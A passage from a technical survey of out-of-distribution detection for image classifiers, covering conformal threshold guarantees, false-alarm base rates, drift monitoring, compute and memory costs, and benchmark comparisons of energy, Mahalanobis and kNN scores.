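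These bounds assume that the user fixes α in advance. A user who picks a threshold after trying several needs a bound that covers all of them at once, which Bates and colleagues also provide. Under that bound, if a threshold flags about 2.5% of 1,000 held-out inputs, its false-alarm rate is at most about 3.8%, with 90% confidence.

Benchmark results have the same kind of sampling error. Novello and colleagues replaced the measured false-alarm rates used to compute AUROC with upper bounds that hold with 99% confidence. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, this lowered AUROC from 86.9% to 85.9% for energy, from 86.7% to 85.5% for Mahalanobis and from 90.7% to 89.7% for kNN.

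#### What the guarantee assumes

All of this depends on future ID inputs resembling the held-out ones. Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, which means that the order of the combined inputs carries no information. Consecutive video frames violate this condition. A new camera can also violate it by causing covariate shift, which can raise the false-alarm rate.

If the change is known, weighting the held-out scores can restore the guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction* gives the example of a medical system calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant's score should then get a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9. This weighting makes the threshold less precise, because 1,000 scores weighted this way give only about as much precision as 550 unweighted ones. In most deployments, nobody knows the weights in advance.

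### How many alarms are real

When outliers are rare, most alarms will be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, of which 100 (1%) are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 false alarms. If the detector's FPR95 is 35%, it catches 65 of the 100 outliers. Only 65 of the 560 alarms, about 12%, are then real.

In general, if a fraction π of inputs is OOD, the share of real alarms is

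π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | ID inputs accepted | False alarms | Outliers caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 495 | 65 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 450 | 650 | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | unknown, at most 65 | at most 40% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90 | unknown, at most 650 | at most 88% |

The same detector at the same threshold looks poor when 1% of inputs are OOD and quite useful when 10% are. Catching more outliers would not help much at 1%, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 595 alarms, of which only 17% would be real. When outliers are this rare, the false-alarm rate has to come down first.

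The 99% rows are incomplete because FPR95 describes only the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting 99% requires a lower threshold, which lets through at least as many outliers, but we can't calculate how many more from FPR95. If the detector still caught 40 of the 100 outliers, 29% of its alarms would be real, but if it caught only 10, just 9% would be, which is worse than at the 95% threshold. AUROC doesn't provide the missing catch rate either, since it averages over all thresholds. Someone who plans to run at 99% needs the catch rate measured at that threshold, on OOD images like those they expect.

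The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high.

#### Setting the share of false alarms directly

When inputs arrive in batches, a user can set a limit α on the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the m inputs in a batch, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the inputs with the r smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps to the limit with conformal p-values, even though those p-values are all computed from the same held-out set. The guarantee again holds on average over held-out sets.

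*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) tested the procedure on a standard set of space-shuttle measurements with a limit of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. Image detectors face a harder task. The procedure also needs a large held-out set. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a batch of 10,000 and a limit of 20%, it flags either nothing or at least 50 inputs, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, is below rα/m only when r is 50 or more. About ten familiar inputs would score below every held-out one by chance, so a group of fewer than 50 flagged inputs could easily contain too many false alarms.

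### One threshold or one per class

A 5% false-alarm rate overall can hide large differences between classes. Guarrera and colleagues, who had noted that typical logits differ from class to class, also measured what this does to acceptance rates. They grouped ID images by predicted class and applied a single 95% threshold to the energy score:

| Network | Lowest acceptance rate of any class | Highest |
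|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 69.7% | 100% |

A nearest-neighbour detector working on the logits was less even, ranging across classes from 88.4% to 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.3% to 100% on CIFAR-100. Part of this spread is noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between classes, compared with the 3.1 points Guarrera and colleagues measured for energy.

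The differences between classes matter most when the mix of classes changes. If the CIFAR-10 class with 91.2% acceptance came to make up most of a system's traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would approach 8.8%, even though the individual images were no more unusual than before. An attacker could also flood the system with images from such a class to hide real alarms among false ones.

The remedy is to group the held-out images by predicted class and set a threshold for each group at the 5th percentile of its scores. Each new input's predicted class then determines which threshold applies. The conformal guarantee holds within each predicted class, but not within each true class, because the classifier makes mistakes.

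Guarrera and colleagues report acceptance rates between 94.9% and 95.0% for every CIFAR-10 class with this method. This range is too narrow for a fair test, because with about 1,000 images per class, rates measured on fresh images would vary by most of a percentage point. The thresholds were probably set on the same images used to measure these rates. Averaged over many OOD sets, the method raised the share of outliers that the energy detector missed from 38% to 41% on CIFAR-10 and from 58% to 66% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100.

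Small classes are the main obstacle to setting a separate threshold for each class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, which leaves each class's false-alarm rate uncertain by about three percentage points. Having 1,000 held-out images per class would require a million in total. A single threshold is the sensible default. Separate thresholds are worthwhile if several hundred held-out images are available for each class and the class mix is likely to change, or if false alarms on one class would be particularly harmful.

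### Noticing a stale threshold

The simplest check is to count alarms. If a threshold is set on 1,000 held-out familiar inputs to flag 5% of them, the next 1,000 familiar inputs should produce about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 once the error in the threshold is included. Eighty alarms would be a clear warning. The cause could be more outliers or a change in the familiar inputs, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which. A sharp fall in alarms should also be investigated, because the scores may have drifted upwards, putting outliers above the threshold.

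Someone who repeats this check every day will eventually see a false warning. Conformal test martingales limit this risk by treating monitoring as a series of bets. In a simple version, the monitor starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it whenever the detector flags an input and multiplies it by 0.947 otherwise. At a 5% alarm rate these factors average 1, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the alarm rate rises to 10% at the start, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 220 inputs.

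A late change is harder to catch because, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes, constant bets slowly lose money while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 uneventful inputs, the wealth in this example has typically fallen below a millionth, and at a 10% alarm rate it would take about 800 more inputs to get back to 1. The choice of reference scores causes another difficulty. If the monitor adds new scores to the reference set as they arrive, inputs from after the change gradually make one another look normal. If it keeps the original set, the proof of the false-warning limit may no longer apply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges this gap and addresses it only with experiments.

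Human labels give more direct evidence. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every flagged input and a small random sample of the accepted ones, and the system adjusts its threshold to limit the share of outliers it accepts. The random sample is essential because missed outliers are found only among accepted inputs. When outliers are rare, however, the sample contains few of them. In the 1% example above, the detector accepts 9,440 inputs, 35 of them OOD, so labelling 2% of the accepted inputs means checking 189 images to find an average of 0.7 outliers. *ASAT* (2025) extends the approach to update the score as well, but its guarantee covers only periods when conditions stay the same.

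The threshold should be reset on a new held-out set when it goes stale or when the classifier, the image preprocessing or the detector's code changes. The set should contain recent inputs that a person has confirmed as familiar, because outliers in unchecked traffic would shift the threshold. In the example with 10% OOD, the detector flags 1,100 of 10,000 inputs. Resetting the threshold to the 5th percentile of that traffic would reduce the alarms to 500, and the detector would then accept many of the outliers.

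## Computing time and memory

All these detectors reuse the classifier's forward pass, so this section compares the computation and memory each one adds. The figures below are for an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. Computation is measured in multiplications, most of which come with an addition, and memory at four bytes per stored number. The forward pass takes about 4.1 billion multiplications per image.

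### Counting the operations

The energy score adds only 1,000 exponentials and a logarithm, and stores nothing but the threshold.

The Mahalanobis score can be very cheap or quite expensive, depending on the code. Taken literally, its formula multiplies a vector by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix once for every class:

1,000 × 2,048² ≈ 4.2 billion multiplications

That is as much work as the forward pass. Nearly all of it is avoidable, because the inverse covariance equals LLᵀ for some triangular matrix L, and therefore

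D_c²(f) = ‖Lᵀf − Lᵀμ_c‖²

The vectors Lᵀμ_c don't depend on the input, so the detector can compute them once and store them. Each new input then needs one matrix product and 1,000 ordinary squared distances:

2,048² + 1,000 × 2,048 ≈ 4.2 million + 2.0 million = 6.2 million multiplications

The stored matrix and vectors contain 6.2 million entries and take up 25 MB. This shortcut requires all classes to share one covariance matrix. With a separate covariance matrix for each class, the detector would again need 4.2 billion multiplications, as well as 16.8 GB to store the matrices.

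An exact kNN search compares the input with every stored example:

1,280,000 × 2,048 ≈ 2.6 billion multiplications

The store takes four times as many bytes, or 10.5 GB. Keeping a random 1% of the examples divides both figures by a hundred.

| Detector | Multiplications per image | Share of a forward pass | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Almost none (1,000 exponentials) | Negligible | None |
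| Mahalanobis, factored | 6.2 million | 0.15% | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis, factored | 10.4 million | 0.25% | 42 MB |
| Mahalanobis, one matrix product per class | 4.2 billion | 102% | 25 MB |
| kNN, all examples | 2.6 billion | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| kNN, 1% of examples | 26 million | 0.6% | 105 MB |

Scaling the features to length 1 adds only a few thousand multiplications, so Mahalanobis++ costs practically the same as the plain score.

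kNN needs more memory and computing time as the training set grows, but Mahalanobis does not. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 512 features, the full kNN store takes up only 102 MB and a search takes 26 million multiplications, so there is no need to reduce either.

### The 2022 timings

Sun and colleagues timed their detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and reported the average per image. Each time includes the forward pass.

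| Detector | Network | Time per image | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Ordinary | 7.04 ms | 58.41% |
| ODIN | Ordinary | 7.05 ms | 56.48% |
| Mahalanobis | Ordinary | 35.83 ms | 87.43% |
| kNN, all examples | Ordinary | 10.31 ms | 54.68% |
| kNN, 1% of examples | Ordinary | 7.04 ms | 54.32% |
| SSD+ | Contrastive | 28.31 ms | 63.24% |
| kNN, all examples | Contrastive | 10.47 ms | 38.47% |
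| kNN, 1% of examples | Contrastive | 7.04 ms | 39.18% |

The full kNN search added 3.27 ms to the forward pass, and the 1% search added no measurable time. Both results are roughly as expected from the arithmetic.

The Mahalanobis score took five times as long as the energy score, although a factored implementation should be about as fast. One possible reason is the input perturbation of the 2018 system, which requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, so perturbing and rescoring would bring the total to about 21 to 28 ms, before any extra work on the distances.

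Sun and colleagues do not state whether they perturbed the input, and the other rows of the table give conflicting evidence. ODIN normally perturbs its input too, but 7.05 ms is too short for a backward pass, so they probably ran it without that step. SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector on contrastive features, still took 28 ms, though their description of it mentions no perturbation. Code that repeats the matrix product for every class, or moves data back and forth between processors, could explain that time. Whatever the cause, 35.83 ms is not a fair estimate of the time the plain Mahalanobis score requires.

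### Why another benchmark found kNN slow

Zhang and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about kNN, naming it among the methods whose more elaborate scoring could raise inference time by "orders of magnitude". They also used ImageNet and a ResNet-50, but timed batches of 200 images on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. They measured the time from when the model received a batch to when the detector returned its scores, averaging five runs after one dry run.

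Multiplications alone cannot explain the tenfold increase. An exact search needs about two thirds as many as the forward pass, so on equally efficient hardware it would raise the total by about 64%. Several differences between the two set-ups could matter more.

How much the nearest-neighbour search slows inference depends on batch size. A GPU processes a single image inefficiently because it spends much of the time starting each layer's computation. In a large batch, a ResNet-50 can take 1 ms per image or less. If the search still takes 3.27 ms, it adds 46% to a forward pass of 7.04 ms but more than 300% to one of 1 ms. Sun and colleagues give neither their batch size nor their hardware, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

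The search takes less time per image in large batches, because a batch of 200 images can share a single read of the 10.5 GB store, while an image scored alone needs a full read. That read takes about 15 ms at 700 GB per second, which is typical of a 24 GB GPU, and about 100 ms at the 100 GB per second of a modest server processor. The 2022 search took 3.27 ms per image. Reading the store separately for each image in that time would require 3.2 TB per second, more than an Nvidia A100 can deliver, so the search probably ran in batches. It is likely to be slower in a system that receives images one at a time.

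The 2022 experiments used Faiss's IndexFlatL2 index, which compares the input with every stored vector and runs on the CPU unless the user moves it to a GPU. If the network runs on a GPU and the index on the CPU, the search can easily take longer than the forward pass, even though it involves fewer multiplications.

**Careless code can take up most of the computing time and memory.** Comparing a batch of 200 images with all the stored examples produces 256 million distances, which take up 1 GB. Sorting them all is wasteful because the detector needs only the k-th smallest for each image. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of k hardly affected speed when k was below about 1,000.

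Reported timings reflect the implementation as much as the method, and ASH is the best evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues also list ASH as slow, although it only prunes and rescales a few thousand features. In newer timings by Park and colleagues, a version of their FOLD detector that includes ASH took about as long as a standard forward pass.

### Timings from 2026

The newer measurements still disagree about kNN. Park and colleagues timed setup and inference separately on ImageNet, using one A100 and batches of 256, and found both kNN and relative Mahalanobis slow at both stages. The kNN result fits the operation count, but the relative Mahalanobis result doesn't, since its 10 million multiplications are negligible compared with a forward pass. The most likely explanation is again code that loops over the classes, so it is worth checking for that loop before giving up on a slow Mahalanobis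 detector.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) reports a far lower overhead for kNN. Its method scores many versions of each image to find the one that appears most in-distribution. In four measurements, kNN took 1.04 to 1.26 times as long as energy. A variant that considers only stored examples of the predicted class took slightly longer, 1.07 to 1.32 times, because it computes all the distances before discarding those from other classes. Storing the examples by class would avoid the unnecessary comparisons. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the search would need only 2.6 million multiplications. Unlike standard kNN, however, this detector would depend on the classifier's prediction.

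The same paper notes that kNN methods generally store features in 16-bit precision. This halves the size of the stored ImageNet features to 5.2 GB and usually speeds up the search on a GPU.

*COMBOOD* reports 6.3 ms per image with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, another OOD test set. This is the time taken by the slower of its kNN and Mahalanobis components, which run in parallel. It therefore measures the delay on a machine that can run both at once, and the total computation is larger.

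These figures may not hold on another system, so anyone with a strict time limit should measure the detector on the intended hardware, at the batch size it will receive in use. GPU operations run in the background, so the timing code must wait for them to finish before it stops the clock. Otherwise, the measured time can be far too low.

### Keeping only part of the training data

Storing only 1% of the examples barely affected detection. On the ordinary network, average FPR95 changed from 54.68% to 54.32% and AUROC from 84.37% to 84.59%, and the largest change on any single OOD set was about one point. On the contrastive network, FPR95 got worse by 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues also tried storing 10% and 50%, and the best FPR95 was similar at every size, provided that k shrank with the sample.

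The detector ranks inputs by distance, which has a much smaller random error than the density estimate. For k neighbours, the error in the density is roughly 1/√k, or 32% for 10 neighbours and 3% for 1,000. If the features effectively vary in 20 dimensions, a 32% error in the density corresponds to an error of only about 1.6% in the distance.

The sample could also miss rare kinds of familiar image. Suppose 64 of a class's 1,280 training images show an unusual variety of the object. A random 1% sample has about an even chance of including none of them. With k = 1,000, the full store would not help much either, because the 1,000th nearest neighbour would fall outside a group of 64. Sampling is riskier for a user who chooses a small k to protect small groups.

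Sampling the same number of images from each class is sensible. A random 1% sample would average 12.8 images per class, but about 18% of classes would have fewer than ten. With k = 10, the tenth neighbour of a familiar image from one of those classes would have to come from another class, and some of these images would look stranger than they should. Taking 13 images from each class avoids this and adds almost no computing time or memory.

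The bounding boxes of Yahiaoui and colleagues also avoid storing every example. On ImageNet, each class has about 35 boxes, and each box has two limits for every monitored quantity. Even if the method monitored only the 2,048 final features, the limits would take up about 570 MB, which is much less than the full kNN store but more than five times the size of a 1% sample.

### Approximate search

An approximate index keeps all the examples but compares the input with only some of them. A common design works as follows:

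1. Divide the stored vectors into cells, for example 4,096 cells of about 312 vectors each, and record the centre of each cell.
2. Compare the new input with the 4,096 centres.
3. Search only the nearest cells, for example 32 of them, which hold about 10,000 vectors.

In this example, each input requires about 14,100 comparisons, or 29 million multiplications, instead of 1.28 million comparisons. That is about as much computation as an exact search of a 1% sample, but the index still needs the full 10.5 GB.

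If a true neighbour lies in a cell that the index skips, the search returns a more distant vector instead. This can make the k-th distance too large but never too small, so the input can look less familiar than it is. Setting the threshold with the same index and number of searched cells used for scoring accounts for the average effect on familiar inputs. If either changes later, the threshold has to be set again.

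Other indexes save memory by compressing the vectors. Cutting each vector into 64 pieces and replacing each piece with a one-byte code shrinks the store from 10.5 GB to about 82 MB. The distances are then estimates, which can be too large or too small.

Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, but their experiments used the exact index, so they do not show how much accuracy an approximate index would lose. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, a 1% sample is simpler and is supported by published results. Approximate search makes more sense for a much larger store, or when k is so small that each stored example matters.

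### Fitting once and updating later

The energy score needs no fitting beyond setting the threshold. Mahalanobis and kNN both require a pass over the training images, which accounts for nearly all of their setup time. For 1.28 million images, this pass takes 2.5 hours at 7.04 ms per image, or 21 minutes at 1 ms. Computing the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score takes about 5.4 trillion multiplications, a thousandth of the work in the forward passes, and factoring it takes less work than classifying a single image.

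Yahiaoui and colleagues measured a similar split for their boxes on CIFAR-100. Setup took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the network and 14 on clustering. It therefore makes sense to save the features from the first pass when comparing several detectors.

kNN needs the ID feature vectors in memory while it is running, but Mahalanobis needs them only during fitting, and even then does not have to hold them all. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless group the two as methods that use a lot of memory because they need these vectors. To fit Mahalanobis without storing every vector, the code can keep a running sum of the features for each class and one running sum of the products ffᵀ, then subtract the class means' contribution at the end. This gives the same covariance as the two-pass procedure, but the subtraction can magnify rounding errors, so the sums should be in 64-bit precision.

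Adding a class is easy if only the final layer changes and the features stay the same:

- For energy, the classifier simply produces one more logit.
- For Mahalanobis, the user computes one new mean, adds the new images' spread to the pooled covariance and factors the matrix again.
- For kNN, the user appends the new feature vectors, about 10.5 MB for 1,280 images.

Yahiaoui and colleagues consider index maintenance a practical drawback of kNN. An exact index only needs rows added and deleted, but an approximate one may need rebuilding once new examples no longer fit its old cells. If training also changes the earlier layers, the old features become useless, and both distance-based detectors need a new full pass over the training data.

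### What the stored data can reveal

Zhang and colleagues warn that kNN is vulnerable to privacy attacks because it stores the features of the training examples. In the simplest attack, someone with access to the network and the stored features tests whether a picture was in the training set by computing its features and looking for an exact match. If the pictures are medical scans, a match may reveal that a person was a patient at a particular hospital.

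With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour score can reveal that a training image is in the store, because its distance is zero. A larger k hides the match from people who see only the score, but it doesn't protect the store itself. Storing only 1% of the examples exposes fewer people, but it reveals just as much about each of them. A better precaution is to build the store from images whose owners have agreed to that use, or to keep it on a server that returns only the decision to accept or flag an input.

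The Mahalanobis detector stores averages, which normally reveal little about any one image, except when a class has very few examples. In a face-recognition system with one class per person, the class mean describes that person's face, and if the class has a single image, the mean is that image's feature vector. The energy detector stores no training data, although the classifier's weights may still reveal something about its training images.

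Requests to delete a training image are easiest to handle with kNN, because the operator only has to remove the image's row from the stored features. With Mahalanobis, the operator must subtract the image's contribution from its class mean and from the covariance, which requires the image or its saved features. Neither step removes what the classifier learned from the image.

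## How the three compare on image benchmarks

Most of the figures so far come from papers that used different networks and test sets, so they cannot be compared directly. Two larger studies allow a direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on a few standard classifiers, while Müller and Hein tested fewer methods on 44 ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet, both studies found kNN strong on far-OOD images and weak on near-OOD ones, but their results for energy and Mahalanobis were almost opposite.

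### OpenOOD v1.5: many scores, few classifiers

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet three times with ordinary cross-entropy and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50 from the public torchvision library. They computed all the post-hoc scores on these networks. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share the same OOD sets. The benchmark leaves out the resized LSUN images used in earlier papers because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect.

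The table gives AUROC in per cent, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD images:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis (plain) | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
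| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| kNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.2 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |

(The near-OOD figure for kNN on CIFAR-100 is the one in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison.)

Plain Mahalanobis came last on every benchmark, and on the three with 100 or more classes it did little better than guessing on near-OOD images. It was also the least stable. Across the three training runs on CIFAR-10, its near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.2 for kNN. Combining several layers had helped Lee and colleagues when they tuned the weights on the test's OOD images, but here the ensemble version scored below the plain one in all eight comparisons and reached only 49.7% on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images.

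On far-OOD images, kNN beat MSP by two to five points on all four benchmarks. On near-OOD images, kNN did worse relative to MSP as the number of classes rose. It was 2.6 points ahead at 10 classes, level at 100, 1.8 points behind at 200 and 4.9 behind at 1,000. One likely reason is that more classes fill the feature space more densely, so an unfamiliar object more often lands close to a stored example. But the ImageNet-1K network was also deeper than the other three and trained differently, so the number of classes may not fully explain the drop.

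Energy also helped mainly with far-OOD images, by half a point on CIFAR-10 and by 4.2 points on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, it stayed within one point of MSP on every dataset. Relative Mahalanobis beat MSP by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than a point, if at all, elsewhere. Outside CIFAR-10, no score in the table beat MSP by a full point on near-OOD images.

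Temperature scaling does about as well with less effort. It divides the logits by a single number, fitted on held-out ID images, before the softmax. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it beat plain MSP in all eight comparisons and scored 77.1% on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images, slightly higher than relative Mahalanobis.

The best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K was ASH, which prunes or rescales the features before computing the energy. It scored 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 75.3% and 78.5%, about 15 points below kNN on both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method wins consistently across datasets.

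Their tables also compare post-hoc scores with methods that require retraining. LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training, reached near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 92.3% and 96.7% on CIFAR-10, ahead of every post-hoc score. On ImageNet-1K it reached 74.6% and 91.5%, well below ASH on an ordinary network. Training with outlier images raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 88.3%, but those outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet. On far-OOD images, this method did worse than kNN.

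### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein downloaded 44 public classifiers with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%, including ResNets, newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, and many kinds of transformer. The OOD images came from OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets. They ran the baselines with published default settings, such as k = 1,000 for kNN, so no score was tuned to individual classifiers.

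The table shows averages over all 44 models. The overall FPR95 weights the five OOD sets equally, so the three far-OOD sets together count for more than the two near-OOD sets.

| Score | FPR95, all sets | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 81.5 |
| kNN | 48.9 | 69.5 | 35.1 | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis (plain) | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 89.1 |
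| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 | 89.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 58.8 | 30.5 | 89.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, length 1 | 38.9 | 53.3 | 29.3 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 23.0 | 91.2 |

The plain Mahalanobis score, which came last in OpenOOD, now beats MSP, energy and kNN. Energy is no better than MSP on FPR95 and 3.5 points worse on AUROC. But as in OpenOOD, kNN beats MSP on far-OOD images and loses to it on near-OOD ones.

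Mahalanobis++, which scales feature vectors to the same length, had the lowest average FPR95 on 30 of the 44 models. On most of the other 14, ViM or another version of Mahalanobis had the lowest. Mahalanobis++ had a lower average than MSP, energy and kNN on every model, but it still accepted more than half of the near-OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

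Müller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++, the winning score. It has nothing to tune, which limits the room for favouring it, but their choice of models and baselines could still have helped. Janiak and colleagues also found that scaling lowered average FPR95, but by only about one point on their 12 transformers, compared with 7.6 points in Müller and Hein's results.

### Two ResNet-50s with opposite rankings

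Both studies include an ImageNet ResNet-50, but the weights come from different training runs. OpenOOD's network classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, and Müller and Hein's classifies 80.9%. The next table compares AUROC on the two networks, averaged over the five OOD sets. The ASH figure for OpenOOD's network comes from Guglielmo and Masana, who ran the same version of ASH as Müller and Hein.

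| Score | OpenOOD's ResNet-50 | Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 60.8% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| MaxLogit | 84.3% | 73.3% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 52.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| kNN | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| MSP | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis (plain) | 66.7% | 86.5% |

On the more accurate network, energy barely beats random guessing, and ReAct, which caps large features before computing the energy, ranks most pairs of images in the wrong order. Plain Mahalanobis rises 20 points, from last place to first. Part of that rise could reflect differences in code, such as how each group inverted the covariance matrix. Energy has no settings and takes one line to compute, so its 31-point drop must come almost entirely from the classifier.

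#### How a training recipe can break the energy score

The weights Müller and Hein used come from torchvision's newer training recipe. It trains for much longer than the old one, blends pairs of training images, and uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9. Blending and smoothing both make the network less likely to score one class far above the others.

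The formula for the energy score suggests why this might matter. As shown earlier, energy equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of MSP. An unfamiliar image usually has a smaller largest logit, which lowers its energy, but also a lower MSP, which raises it. Differences in the largest logit easily outweigh the MSP term when the largest logits are big, but the MSP term can matter more when training keeps these logits small.

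Suppose a familiar image has a largest logit of 7 and an MSP of 0.5, and an unfamiliar image has a largest logit of 4.8 and an MSP of 0.05:

| Image | Largest logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7.0 | 0.50 | 7.0 + 0.69 = 7.69 |
| Unfamiliar | 4.8 | 0.05 | 4.8 + 3.00 = 7.80 |

MaxLogit and MSP both rank the familiar image higher, but energy ranks the unfamiliar one higher. With 1,000 classes, the second term of the energy score can add as much as 6.9, which is enough to cause misrankings like this one.

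The measurements fit this account. MaxLogit and energy are practically equal on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, but MaxLogit is more than 20 points better on the newer ResNet-50. The same gap appears on other networks where energy fails. For a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 90.9% for energy and 70.2% for MaxLogit. But neither study varied one part of the training recipe at a time, so the evidence does not isolate smoothing or blending as the cause.

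A more controlled comparison in OpenOOD shows that a change in training can help one score and harm another. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with RegMixup, which adds blended images to ordinary training. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.1% for MSP but fell from 82.4% to 79.4% for ASH. On ImageNet-1K, RegMixup raised MSP's AUROC by one point and left ASH's about the same.

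#### ASH and the contrastive network

ASH shows how badly a ranking from one network can transfer. It was the best post-hoc method on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, yet its average FPR95 over the 44 models was 90.7%. Guessing at random would give 95%. One reason, as explained earlier, is that many modern networks have negative features. Guglielmo and Masana found the same collapse outside ResNets:

| ImageNet network | Energy, FPR95 | ASH-S, FPR95 |
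|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (OpenOOD's) | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 98.7% |

Negative features cannot be the whole explanation. The three ordinary ResNets among Müller and Hein's models have no negative features in the penultimate layer, and ASH still accepted about 80% of OOD images on each of them.

ASH came first on only one of the 44 networks, a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where its FPR95 was 40.6%. On this network, plain Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 95.5%, no better than guessing, and relative Mahalanobis was nearly as bad at 90.2%. Mahalanobis++ had 44.5%, slightly better than kNN (47.0%) and energy (47.3%). Contrastive training compares features only after scaling them to length 1, so their original length is free to vary. That probably explains why plain Mahalanobis did so badly and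 why scaling the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, helped so much.

### What pretraining changes

Many of the 44 models had learned to classify a much larger set of images before their final training on ImageNet-1K. For 23 of them, that earlier training used labelled images from roughly 12,000 to 22,000 classes. The other 21 include networks trained only on ImageNet-1K and a few pretrained in other ways. Averaging Müller and Hein's FPR95 figures separately for the two groups gives:

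| Score | 23 models with large-scale labelled pretraining | 21 other models |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| Energy | 38.1% | 69.3% |
| kNN | 42.5% | 55.9% |
| Mahalanobis (plain) | 36.4% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 36.0% | 48.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 29.0% | 41.4% |

Energy is the only score whose standing changes sharply between the two groups. In the first group, it comes close to plain Mahalanobis and beats MSP on 22 of the 23 models. In the second, it is the worst of the six scores on average and beats MSP on only four of the 21 models. Because of this split, few models have results close to Energy's overall average of 53.0%.

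The two groups also differ in size and accuracy, so a matched pair of models is better evidence. Müller and Hein tested two versions of ConvNeXt-B, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one pretrained on the larger collection. Pretraining lowered FPR95 from 61.4% to 41.7% for MSP, from 58.7% to 37.2% for kNN, from 54.2% to 33.6% for plain Mahalanobis and from 90.9% to 40.1% for energy.

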